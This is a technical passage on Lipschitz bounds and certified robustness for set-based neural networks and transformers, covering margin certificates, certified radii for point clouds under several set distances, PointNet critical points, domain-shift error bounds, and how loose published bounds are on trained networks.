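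The derivative of the softmax depends on the attention weights, which a bound based only on norms ignores. Its norm is $1/n$ when $n$ elements share the weight equally, and close to 0 when one element has almost all the weight. The worst case, $\tfrac12$, occurs when two elements share the weight equally. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses this dependence to prove a tighter local bound for self-attention, and proposes a training penalty that keeps the derivative small. Such a local bound certifies a region only if it holds at every input in that region.

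*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard self-attention need bounded inputs. It describes this as a minor restriction, since a language model has only finitely many possible inputs. Transformers also contain normalisation layers that rescale each vector to a set length, which fixes $R$ for the attention layer. But the rescaling $x \mapsto x/\|x\|$ has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero, where it sends 0.001 to 1 and −0.001 to −1. Adding a small $\varepsilon > 0$ under the square root in the denominator restores a finite constant, of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each normalisation layer contributes a factor of about 1,000.

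### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed the normalisation layers and controlled the weights instead. After every training step, they limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix. They also divided the attention scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a constant of 1 if its input vectors have unit size. Around each block of an $N$-layer network, they replaced the usual $x + \text{block}(x)$ by

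$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x).$$

Even if each block has constant 1, the usual form can double the bound at every layer, while the weighted form keeps it at 1. The bounds measure an input change by the token that changes most, much as the Wasserstein-$\infty$ distance does for sets.

A small model with a bound below 2 predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On web text, with 145 million parameters, a low bound cost much more accuracy:

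| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular values capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Capped at 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard model | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The singular values here are rescaled to account for the shape of each matrix. When they are allowed to exceed 1, the weighted form no longer keeps the bound small, and the bound grows rapidly with depth. A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless for certification, but the true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their model operates far from the worst case, but small activations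 alone do not limit how fast the output changes.

Two papers change the attention formula. *ROAD* (2026), on adversarial training for model distillation, scores pairs of vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a factor with a fixed maximum. The scores therefore stay bounded however long the vectors are. The paper proves a bound for a small transformer on a convex set of inputs, provided the transformer's linear maps have norm at most 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds self-attention with Lipschitz constant at most 1 from gradient flows, which follow the steepest descent of a function, and studies what networks of these layers can approximate.

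Researchers who certify image classifiers have often dropped attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with a shift that has Lipschitz constant 1 and no trained parameters. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales certified classifiers to billions of parameters, also avoids attention because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". A shift moves features between neighbouring positions in an image, so it has no direct counterpart for an unordered set.

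## From a bound to a guarantee: elements moved, added or replaced

The largest change a Lipschitz bound can certify depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest class scores.

### The margin certificate

Let $f(X)$ be the vector of class scores for a set $X$, let $t$ be the predicted class, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for $f$ under some distance $d$ between sets. Suppose $X$ changes to $Y$ and the score vector changes by $\Delta$. The lead of class $t$ over a rival class $i$ then changes by $\Delta_t - \Delta_i$, and

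$$|\Delta_t - \Delta_i| \le \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\Delta_t^2 + \Delta_i^2} \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt2\,L\,d(X,Y).$$

No rival can catch up as long as the right side is smaller than the margin. This gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change of the input can alter the predicted class:

$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the leading score falls and another class's score rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this certificate for images, with Euclidean distance between pixel vectors. The proof uses only the definition of a Lipschitz bound, so it also holds for EMD, the Hausdorff distance and the matching distance.

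A large margin alone does not imply stability. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten also multiplies every margin and $L$ by ten, so the radius stays the same. If the network ends in a softmax, the certificate can use the scores that enter the softmax, because it preserves their order.

A second version of the certificate replaces $\sqrt2$ and the norm of the last layer by something more precise. Let $w_i$ be the row of the last weight matrix that produces the score of class $i$, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ be a bound for the network without that layer. The lead over class $i$ then changes by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_t - w_i\|\,d(X,Y)$, so

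$$r = \min_{i \ne t}\; \frac{f_t(X) - f_i(X)}{L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_t - w_i\|}.$$

This radius is never smaller than the first if $L$ is $L_{\text{sub}}$ times the norm of the last layer, because $\|w_t - w_i\|$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times that norm. The class that limits the radius need not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, with $L_{\text{sub}} = 3.6$, a class that scores 1.8 below the top class and whose row is 0.9 away from the top class's row gives a radius of 0.56. A class that scores 2.4 below the top class but whose row is 1.4 away gives a smaller radius of 0.48.

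Any looseness in the Lipschitz bound carries over to both versions. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, while an attack needed a median change of 0.97 to flip the label. That is about 80 times the certified radius, mostly because the Lipschitz bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant.

### What each change costs

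To use a certified radius, we need to know how far a given change moves a set. The table gives the distance between a set of $n$ elements and its changed version. Nikolentzos and Skianis derive most of the entries.

| Change | EMD | Hausdorff | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One element moves by $\delta$ | $\delta/n$ | at most $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| An element $w$ joins | average distance from $w$ to the $n$ elements, divided by $n+1$ | distance from $w$ to the nearest element | $\lVert w\rVert$ |
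| An element $w$ leaves | average distance from $w$ to the others, divided by $n$ | distance from $w$ to the nearest other element | $\lVert w\rVert$ |
| Every element moves by at most $\delta$ | at most $\delta$ | at most $\delta$ | at most $n\delta$ |

Replacing an element is the same as moving it, because the elements of a set are identified only by their values. If the new element is at distance $\delta$ from the old one, the first row applies.

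**One element moves.** The matching distance is exactly $\delta$, the distance the element moves. It is at most $\delta$ because each element can be paired with its own new position. It is at least $\delta$ because the sum of the elements moves by $\delta$ and has Lipschitz constant 1 under the matching distance. Dividing by $n$ gives an EMD of $\delta/n$. The Hausdorff distance can be much smaller than $\delta$. If a point moves from one dense part of a cloud to another, its old and new positions are both close to other points, and the Hausdorff distance is at most the larger of the two nearest-neighbour distances.

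**An element joins.** Each old element's share of the mass falls from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$, and the surplus travels to $w$. The work is

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)}\sum_{i=1}^n \|v_i - w\|.$$

This is always the exact value of the EMD, though Nikolentzos and Skianis state it as an upper bound. The feature $g(v) = \|v - w\|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, and adding $w$ lowers its average by exactly this amount, because $g(w) = 0$. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, the EMD is therefore at least this amount. For the matching distance, padding the smaller set with a zero vector turns the addition into a move from the origin to $w$, so the distance is $\|w\|$.

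If all elements move by the same vector of length $\delta$, the three upper limits in the last row are exact. The mean moves by $\delta$, so the EMD is at least $\delta$. The element furthest along the direction of movement ends up at least $\delta$ away from every element's old position, so the Hausdorff distance is also $\delta$.

### Radii for the example network

The example network of the earlier section on whole networks has $L_\rho L_\phi = 3.6$ and a pooled width of 64. Suppose it classifies a cloud of 100 points with a margin of 1.8. The class is safe as long as the score vector moves by less than $1.8/\sqrt2 = 1.27$. Dividing 1.27 by each bound gives the certified radius:

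| Pooling | Distance | Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | EMD | 3.6 | 0.354 |
| Sum | Matching, equal sizes | 3.6 | 0.354 |
| Maximum | Hausdorff | 28.8 | 0.044 |
| Maximum | Matching, equal sizes | 3.6 | 0.354 |

With mean pooling, moving one point by $\delta$ changes the cloud by only $\delta/100$ in EMD, so a single point can move by up to 35 units without changing the prediction. If all 100 points move, each can move by up to 0.354. Qi and colleagues scale each cloud to fit in the unit sphere, where no point can move by more than 2. Moving $k$ points then changes the cloud by at most $2k/100$, which is below 0.354 for $k \le 17$. Replacing any 17 or fewer of the 100 points therefore leaves the mean network's prediction unchanged, as long as the new points also lie in the sphere.

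With maximum pooling, the Hausdorff bound certifies an added point only if it lies within 0.044 of an existing one. It certifies any number of such additions at once, because the Hausdorff distance depends only on the point farthest from its nearest neighbour in the other set. For a single moved point, the Hausdorff bound allows a move of 0.044 in general, while the matching bound allows 0.354. If all 100 points move, the matching bound allows each to move only 0.0035, so the Hausdorff bound is better.

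A third bound helps when an intermediate number of points move. For sets of equal size, maximum pooling also has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to the Frobenius distance minimised over orderings. If $k$ points each move by $\delta$, this distance is at most $\sqrt k\,\delta$, while the matching distance can be as large as $k\delta$. The table shows how far each of $k$ points can move under the three bounds for maximum pooling.

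| Points that move | Matching | Frobenius | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.125 | 0.044 |
| 64 | 0.0055 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.035 | 0.044 |

A change is safe if any one of these bounds certifies it, so it makes sense to compute several and use the best one for each kind of change.

### Splitting a change into steps

Bounds in different distances can also be combined. If $X$ changes to $Z$ and then $Z$ changes to $Y$, the triangle inequality gives

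$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le L_1\,d_1(X,Z) + L_2\,d_2(Z,Y),$$

where each step can use whichever distance and bound suit it best.

This improves the result for a point added to the maximum network. Let $w$ be the new point and $u$ its nearest neighbour in the cloud. Adding a second copy of $u$ leaves the output unchanged, because the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is zero. Moving that copy to $w$ keeps the number of points at 101, so the matching bound applies and the output changes by at most $3.6\,\|w - u\|$. The new point can therefore be up to 0.354 from an existing one, eight times as far as the Hausdorff bound alone allows. Reversing the steps gives the same limit for removing a point.

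The guarantee can also hold when a point is replaced by one far away. Suppose the old point is at distance $a$ from one of the points that stay, and the new point is at distance $b$ from one of them. We can move the old point onto its neighbour, exchange that duplicate for a duplicate of the new point's neighbour, and move the second duplicate to the new position. The exchange adds no Hausdorff distance because duplicates don't affect it, so the predicted class cannot change if $a + b < 0.354$, however far apart the old and new positions are.

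The next table collects the best of these limits for the three versions of the example network, each with a margin of 1.8.

| Change | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by | 35.4 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| All 100 points move by | 0.354 | 0.0035 | 0.044 |
| A point $w$ joins | average distance to the cloud below 35.7 | $\lVert\phi(w)\rVert$ below 1.06 | distance to the nearest point below 0.354 |

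Adding a point $w$ to the sum network's input set changes the pooled vector by exactly $\phi(w)$, so the entry for this case does not use a distance between sets. The scores change by at most $L_\rho\|\phi(w)\| = 1.2\,\|\phi(w)\|$, which must stay below 1.27 for the guarantee to hold.

The mean network has the largest radii for movements in this table, but it is not necessarily the most robust in practice, because trained networks differ in their margins and weights and these limits describe worst cases. In tests by Nikolentzos and Skianis, maximum pooling was more robust than mean pooling to small noise on every element.

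### PointNet's critical points

Qi and colleagues proved a different kind of stability result for maximum pooling, which needs no Lipschitz constant and no margin. For each of the $K$ coordinates of the pooled vector, choose one point of the cloud that attains the maximum. The chosen points form the critical set $C$, which has at most $K$ members because one point may attain several maxima. Let $N$ be the region of all positions $p$ whose features are no larger than the pooled vector in any coordinate:

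$$N = \{\,p : \phi_k(p) \le \max_{v\in X}\phi_k(v)\ \text{for every } k\,\}.$$

Any cloud that contains $C$ and lies inside $N$ has the same pooled vector as $X$, because the points of $C$ keep every maximum at least as high as before and no point of $N$ can raise any of them. The output network receives the same vector, so all class scores stay the same.

A small example uses six features for each point in space: its three coordinates and their negatives. The pooled vector records the largest and smallest value of each coordinate, which describes the smallest box around the cloud. The critical set consists of at most six points that touch the sides of the box, and $N$ is the whole box. Adding or removing points inside the box does not change the output, as long as the critical points stay. If the cloud is a hollow shell, a new point at its centre is far from every existing point, so the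 Hausdorff distance is large even though the output stays the same.

Checking whether a new point belongs to $N$ takes one pass through the element network. To draw the whole region, Qi and colleagues passed the points of a cube with edge length 2 through the network and kept those that met the condition. A computer can test only finitely many positions, but a Lipschitz bound on the element network extends the result to positions between them. If every feature at a tested position is below its maximum by at least $g$, every position within $g/L_\phi$ of it also belongs to $N$.

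The theorem's limit on the number of critical points is informative only when the pooled width is smaller than the number of points in the cloud. With a pooled width of 64 and 100 points, at least 36 points can be removed together without changing the output. The published PointNet has 1,024 pooled coordinates and reads 1,024 points, so the limit allows every point to be critical, and one has to find the critical set for each cloud. Qi and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by only 3.8% when a random half of the points was missing. The theorem can't fully explain this, because random deletion also removes critical points.

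The theorem also gives no guarantee when a critical point moves, however slightly. Lipschitz bounds cover that case, and they combine well with the theorem. If a new point $w$ lies outside $N$, the pooled vector rises only in the coordinates where $\phi(w)$ exceeds the old maximum. Let $e$ be the length of the vector of these excesses. The scores move by at most $L_\rho\,e$, so in the example network the predicted class stays the same if $e$ is below 1.06. This test needs a Lipschitz bound only for the output network.

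The proof assumes that the element network gives a point the same output in every cloud, which is not true in the full PointNet, with its alignment networks. But the alignment networks are small PointNets with maximum pooling, so the argument extends to them. If a change keeps the critical points of both alignment networks and of the main network, and every new point lies in the regions of all three networks, both alignment matrices and the final output stay the same. The combined critical set can have up to $3 \times 1{,}024 = 3{,}072$ points, so here too the number of critical points alone guarantees little.

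### Resampling the same shape

Two scans of an object with different numbers of points produce sets whose elements all differ and need not correspond, but both sets approximate the same surface. Levin and colleagues use the surface as an intermediate step. Their framework extends a suitable network from finite sets to the limit objects that samples approach as they grow. For mean pooling, the limit object is a probability distribution, and the network averages $\phi$ over it.

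Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which a scanner draws its points, and let $X_n$ and $X_m$ be samples of $n$ and $m$ points. For a mean network with bound $L$ under EMD,

$$\|f(X_n) - f(X_m)\| \le L\,\big(d_{\text{EMD}}(X_n,\mu) + d_{\text{EMD}}(\mu,X_m)\big).$$

If samples of size $n$ approach $\mu$ at a rate $R(n)$, the network's outputs on two samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ differ by at most a constant times $R(n) + R(m)$. Levin and colleagues prove this for all networks whose extension to the limit objects is Lipschitz on bounded regions.

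For independent random samples and a fixed mean network, we can put numbers on the difference. If all points lie within distance $R$ of the origin, the features $\phi(v)$ have a total variance of at most $(L_\phi R)^2$. The averages over two independent samples then have a mean squared distance of at most $(L_\phi R)^2(1/n + 1/m)$, so the root-mean-square difference between the outputs is at most

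$$L_\rho L_\phi R\,\sqrt{\frac1n + \frac1m}.$$

With the example's bound of 3.6, $R = 1$, and samples of 1,000 and 250 points, this is 0.25. By Chebyshev's inequality, there is at least a 96% probability that the outputs differ by less than 1.27, the amount that a margin of 1.8 tolerates. This applies only to random samples, not to points that an attacker chooses.

Maximum pooling needs samples without large gaps. If every place on the surface lies within $r$ of some point in each sample, then each sample is within Hausdorff distance $r$ of the surface, and the two samples are within $2r$ of each other. For the example network, $2r$ must be below 0.044. On a unit sphere, one point covers an area of $\pi r^2$ out of $4\pi$, so each sample needs at least $4/r^2$ points, which is about 8,200. Random samples need more because some of their points cover the same area. For two existing scans, computing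 the Hausdorff distance between them directly is better, since it may be much smaller than $2r$.

Levin and colleagues also bound the difference between the average loss on $N$ training sets of $n$ elements each and the expected loss on the full distribution of limit objects. One part of the bound is proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant (or to 1, if the constant is smaller) and to the distance between the limit objects and their $n$-point samples. This part shrinks as $n$ grows. The rest shrinks as $N$ grows, at a rate that depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible inputs. For varied data this number can be enormous, and the bound is then useful only when $N$ is very large.

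### Error when the data change

A classifier may also face new data that differ systematically from its training data, such as longer documents or scans from another sensor. In 2018, Shen and colleagues proved a theorem that uses a Lipschitz bound to limit the average error on the new data. Nikolentzos and Skianis apply this theorem to set networks that classify inputs into two classes.

Let $\mu_S$ be the distribution of the source data, on which the network was trained, and $\mu_T$ the distribution of the target data. Let $y(X)$ be the correct label, 0 or 1, and let $h(X)$ be the network's output. The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the average of $|h(X) - y(X)|$ over the source data, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the same average over the target data. The theorem states that

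$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + 2L\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T) + \lambda.$$

$W_1$ is again an earth mover's distance, but here the objects that move are whole sets. The distance between two sets is their EMD for a mean network, or their Hausdorff distance for a maximum network. If each target set is a source set whose points have all moved by at most 0.05, then $W_1$ is at most 0.05. $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$ over all functions $h^*$ in the class of allowed networks.

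The proof compares $h$ with this best function $h^*$. If both have Lipschitz bound $L$, their difference $|h - h^*|$ has bound $2L$, so its average changes by at most $2L\,W_1$ between source and target. Hence

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \operatorname{mean}_T|h - h^*| \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \operatorname{mean}_S|h - h^*| + 2L\,W_1.$$

The source average of $|h - h^*|$ is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$, and the source and target errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$. The argument uses the Lipschitz bound for both $h$ and $h^*$, so $L$ has to be a Lipschitz constant for every network in the class. Nikolentzos and Skianis describe $L$ as the constant of $h$ alone, which is not enough.

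Computing $\lambda$ requires labels for the target data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the target error directly. In practice, one has to assume that $\lambda$ is small, meaning that some network in the class does well on both kinds of data. A stricter limit on $L$ reduces the middle term, but it also makes this assumption less plausible, because it leaves fewer functions in the class and so $\lambda$ can only stay the same or grow.

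The output $h$ also has to be a real-valued score, such as a probability. Nikolentzos and Skianis define $h$ as a function with values 0 and 1, but such a function has a finite Lipschitz constant only if it is constant. If the points of one cloud move continuously to the positions of another cloud with a different predicted label, the output jumps between 0 and 1 somewhere along the way. The clouds on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit.

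When the network outputs a probability, $\epsilon$ measures the average gap between that probability and the label, not the share of wrong predictions. If the network predicts class 1 whenever $h$ exceeds one half, every wrong prediction has a gap of at least one half, so the share of wrong predictions is at most $2\epsilon$.

For example, suppose every network in the class computes a single score with bound 3.6 and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is at most $\tfrac14$, so the probability has bound $L = 0.9$. With a source error of 0.08, $W_1 = 0.05$ and an assumed $\lambda$ of 0.05, the target error is at most $0.08 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.22$. This guarantees only that at most 44% of the target predictions are wrong, while random guessing would get 50% wrong.

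## Measurements on trained networks: slack, perturbations and shifted data

Nikolentzos and Skianis measured how close trained set networks come to their Lipschitz bounds on two datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed 3D objects in 40 categories, and they represented each object by 100 points. Polarity contains 10,662 short film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Reviews average about 20 words, and they represented each word by a vector of 300 numbers taken from a pre-trained language model.

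### Pooling on its own

The first experiment tests the pooling step alone. For each dataset they trained three networks, one each for mean, sum and maximum pooling. The element and output networks had two layers each, with 64 coordinates in every hidden layer. They fed in test samples and recorded the set of vectors that entered the pooling step and the single vector that left it. They chose 100 test samples at random, which gave 4,950 pairs. For every pair they computed the three distances between the sets and the Euclidean distance between the pooled vectors. On a scatter plot of output distance against input distance, a Lipschitz bound is a straight line through the origin, and no pair can lie above it.

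No pair exceeded the bound. The point clouds all have 100 points, so seven of the nine combinations of pooling and distance have a finite Lipschitz constant. The pairs came close to the bound for the mean and the sum but stayed well below it for the maximum. The reviews in Polarity differ in length, so only three combinations have a finite constant there. The bounds for the mean and the sum were again tighter than the one for the maximum.

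Shifting all 100 vectors by the same vector of length $\delta$ is enough to produce this ranking. The EMD and the Hausdorff distance are then $\delta$, and the matching distance is $100\delta$. The mean and the maximum move by $\delta$, and the sum moves by $100\delta$. The table shows the ratio of the bound to the actual change.

| Pooling | EMD | Hausdorff | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | no bound | 1 |
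| Sum | 1 | no bound | 1 |
| Maximum | 100 | 8 | 100 |

Maximum pooling needs the constant of 100 under EMD only for changes concentrated in one element. Two different objects differ in nearly all their points, so comparing random objects makes this bound look about as loose as it can. The bound would be much tighter on pairs that differ in a single point.

### Whole networks with one layer on each side

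For the second experiment, Nikolentzos and Skianis trained smaller networks with one affine layer with matrix $W$, the pooling step, and a second affine layer with matrix $V$. A ReLU and a last affine layer then produce the class scores, but the measurements use the output of the second affine layer. The Lipschitz constant of each of the first two affine layers is the largest singular value of its matrix, so both factors of the bound are exact.

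On ModelNet40, the bounds were tight for mean pooling, fairly loose for sum pooling and very loose for maximum pooling. On Polarity, where only the mean and the maximum have a bound, both bounds were fairly loose.

The difference between mean and sum on ModelNet40 cannot come from the pooling step. With 100 points in every cloud, the sum is 100 times the mean and the matching distance is 100 times the EMD. Two networks with the same weights would therefore produce identical plots up to scale. The training must have led to different weights, with $V$ and $W$ aligned better in the mean network than in the sum network. (The choice of test samples may also contribute.)

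These small networks are also a narrow test. The mean network's output depends only on the three coordinates of the cloud's centre of mass, not on the object's shape, because an affine layer commutes with averaging, as noted earlier. The EMD is at least the distance between the two centres, and it equals that distance when one cloud is a shifted copy of the other. A tight bound here therefore means that displacement between objects accounts for much of the EMD, and it is weak evidence about networks that recognise shape. If the mean network had first moved each cloud's centre to the origin, as the network in the pooling experiment did, it would have given every cloud the same output.

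With maximum pooling, coordinate $k$ of the pooled vector is the largest value of $w_k \cdot v + b_k$ over the cloud, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. This measures how far the cloud extends in the direction $w_k$. In a network with 64 such features, the pooled vector depends only on the extent of the cloud's convex hull in 64 directions, and points inside the hull have no effect. A solid ball of points and a hollow one can be far apart in Hausdorff distance and still produce nearly the same output. Part of the looseness of the bound for maximum pooling therefore comes from differences between objects that have little or no effect on this network's output.

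The number of dimensions probably explains the result for Polarity. Suppose the word vectors in two 20-word reviews are drawn independently from the same distribution, whose total standard deviation is $s$. With hundreds of dimensions, almost any two vectors are about $\sqrt2\,s$ apart, so every way of matching the words gives about the same average distance, and the EMD is close to $\sqrt2\,s$. The mean vectors of the two reviews are only about $\sqrt2\,s/\sqrt{20}$ apart. The bound for mean pooling is then about 4.5 times too large before the layers add any slack.

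Nikolentzos and Skianis also report how strongly output distance correlates with input distance. On Polarity, the highest correlation for whole networks was 0.55, for mean pooling and EMD, and some correlations were negative. On ModelNet40, a network with attention pooling had much lower correlations than the others. They take this as confirmation that attention has no Lipschitz constant, but low correlations cannot establish that, because a function with a small constant can still have output distances that correlate poorly with input distances. Attention pooling does have a finite constant under EMD on clouds of limited extent.

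### Where the slack comes from

**Directions that do not line up.** The product $\|V\|_2\|W\|_2$ is too large unless $W$ sends the vector it stretches most to the direction that $V$ stretches most. A $64 \times 64$ matrix with independent, normally distributed entries stretches a typical vector by only about half its largest singular value, so for random weights the product is too large by a factor of roughly 2. Merging the two matrices into $VW$ would remove this slack from the mean and sum networks of the second experiment.

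The product of layer norms can overestimate a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant because it treats every ReLU as if it passed its input on, even when the unit is switched off. For example, a network can compute the absolute value function as $|x| = \operatorname{ReLU}(x) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$, with layer matrices $(1,-1)^\top$ and $(1, 1)$. Each matrix has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, but only one of the two units is active at a time and the true constant is 1. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) trained ReLU networks on this function from 20 random starting points. Their exact constants averaged 1.15, while the products of their layer norms averaged 3.12.

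**The factor for maximum pooling.** The factor $\sqrt K$ in the general Hausdorff bound, where $K$ is the pooled width, assumes that all $K$ maxima move by the full distance. The earlier proof gives a smaller factor for a specific pair of sets. If $c_X$ elements of $X$ and $c_Y$ elements of $Y$ are enough to attain all the maxima, then at most $c_X + c_Y$ elements can be responsible for the changes, and

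$$\|\max X - \max Y\| \le \sqrt{\min(K,\; c_X + c_Y)}\; d_H(X,Y).$$

With $K = 64$ and ten such elements in each set, the factor falls from 8 to about 4.5. For networks with a single affine layer before pooling, $\sqrt3$ is enough, as shown earlier. Using $\sqrt{64}$ instead of $\sqrt3$ changes the apparent slack of the same network by a factor of 4.6.

**Growth with the size of the set.** Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, work out a bound for a shallow variant of Deep Sets. Its first layer adds to each of the $n$ elements a multiple of the sum of all elements. A ReLU follows, and then the network adds everything up. All weights lie between −1 and 1. In the Frobenius distance, the first layer has norm at most $1 + n$ and the final sum has norm $\sqrt n$, so the whole network has the bound

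$$\sqrt n\,(1+n).$$

This is 10 for 4 elements and 1,010 for 100. Berman and colleagues describe the growth as linear, but their own formula grows faster, like $n^{3/2}$. They also insert $n = 24$, the number of orderings of their four-element set, instead of its size, $n = 4$.

The output can change by nearly as much as this growing bound allows. This happens when all weights are close to 1 and all elements are positive and increase by the same amount. The growth comes from the sums, and replacing both with means changes the bound to $2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.2 for 100 elements. The bound is loose for data in which the elements never all move together.

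Berman and colleagues needed the constant to prove a minimum for the network's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. The constant is in the denominator, so a large constant makes the minimum tiny. They obtain a minimum of 0.001, and setting $n = 4$ in the bound above would give about 0.003.

### Upper limits against lower estimates

For any pair of inputs, the output distance divided by the input distance is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant lies between the highest ratio found and the proved bound. In a scatter plot of 4,950 pairs, the gap between the highest points and the line marking the bound therefore reflects both slack in the bound and steep regions that the pairs missed. Pairs of distant inputs are especially likely to miss steep regions, because their ratio averages the slope over the whole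 path from one input to the other.

Separating the two requires the exact constant, which Splittgerber computed for small trained networks with piecewise linear activation functions. Like the ReLU networks described earlier, such a network acts as a single matrix within each region of its input space, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these matrices. The algorithm starts with the whole space and computes an upper limit on the norm of every matrix that could occur there. It then splits the space according to whether a particular unit is on or off, and keeps splitting the part with the highest upper limit. It discards any part whose upper limit is below a norm already found elsewhere. The upper and lower limits agree when no parts remain to split, and both are valid if the algorithm stops earlier.

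The table shows results for networks trained on tabular data about wine quality, abalone and bike sharing. MaxMin is an activation function that sorts values in pairs instead of setting negative ones to zero. LipSDP is the semidefinite program described earlier, in the version with one weight per neuron. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Network | Highest sampled slope | Exact constant | LipSDP | Product of norms |
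|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 12 units per layer, ReLU | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.84 | 5.86 |
| Wine, 12 units per layer, MaxMin | – | 2.79 | 2.87 | 3.78 |
| Wine, 24 units per layer, MaxMin | 1.63 | 4.23 | 4.70 | 6.10 |
| Abalone, ReLU | – | 11.21 | – | 14.27 |
| Abalone, MaxMin | – | 4.49 | 8.83 | 10.41 |
| Bike sharing, ReLU | – | 10,802 | – | 30,848 |

The product was between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact constant. This is much less than the factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer that Scaman and Virmaux derived for random directions. By that estimate, the product for the bike-sharing network, which has three activation layers, could have been 31 times the exact constant, but it was only 2.9 times. These networks have at most 13 inputs and 24 units in a layer, so the figures may not hold for large ones.

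Sampling was unreliable, reaching 96% of the exact constant in the first network but only 39% in the third. The sampled slopes come from the derivative at five million grid points, which took a few seconds to compute. Both networks have 11 inputs, so a grid of that size has only about four positions per input. For the third network, the product bound is 3.7 times the sampled slope but only 1.4 times the exact constant, so the sampled slope alone would make the bound look much looser than it is. The same caution applies to the image classifier of Tsuzuku and colleagues, whose bound was about 40 times an estimate of the true constant. It applies even more to random pairs of point clouds, which have 300 coordinates each.

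In the experiments, the version of LipSDP with constraints on pairs of neurons also returned invalid bounds for two networks. For the first wine network it returned 1.30, which is below the sampled slope of 1.68 and so cannot be an upper bound. For the bike-sharing network it returned 5,895, about half the exact constant. Splittgerber calls the wine figure implausible but does not explain it. One possible explanation is that the theorem behind the pair constraints is false, as known counterexamples show, so even a solver that works correctly can return a number that is too small.

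Exact computation soon becomes too slow. The bike-sharing network took about 11 hours, and the algorithm had not finished after 24 hours on its MaxMin counterpart. But a point cloud's element network has only three inputs, which makes it a far easier case. In three dimensions, 64 hidden units divide space into at most

$$\binom{64}{0} + \binom{64}{1} + \binom{64}{2} + \binom{64}{3} = 43{,}745$$

regions. A computer can check that many matrix norms quickly. The two-layer element networks that Nikolentzos and Skianis trained on ModelNet40 for their pooling and perturbation tests have this form, so their exact constants are within reach. For word vectors with 300 coordinates, the limit is $2^{64}$ regions and the method is hopeless.

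Better algorithms can also tighten an upper bound without changing the network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lowered the bounds that a fast method gives for existing three-layer networks, which recognise handwritten digits and have 100 to 400 units per layer, by changing only how the method chooses its own weights. Some of the slack in a published bound may therefore come from the method used to compute it.

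### Local constants

A certificate for one input needs a Lipschitz bound only in the neighbourhood of that input. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes global bounds as typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour, and local constants as tighter but intractable to compute exactly. For the larger wine network, Splittgerber measured both. The global constant is 4.23. In a box around the origin, in which each input varies by at most the stated amount, the constant and the computing time were:

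| Largest change per input | Local constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 seconds |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 seconds |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 seconds |

The smallest box lowers the constant by 22%, which would increase a certified radius by 27%, as long as that radius fits inside the box. Computation time falls by more because a small box contains fewer regions.

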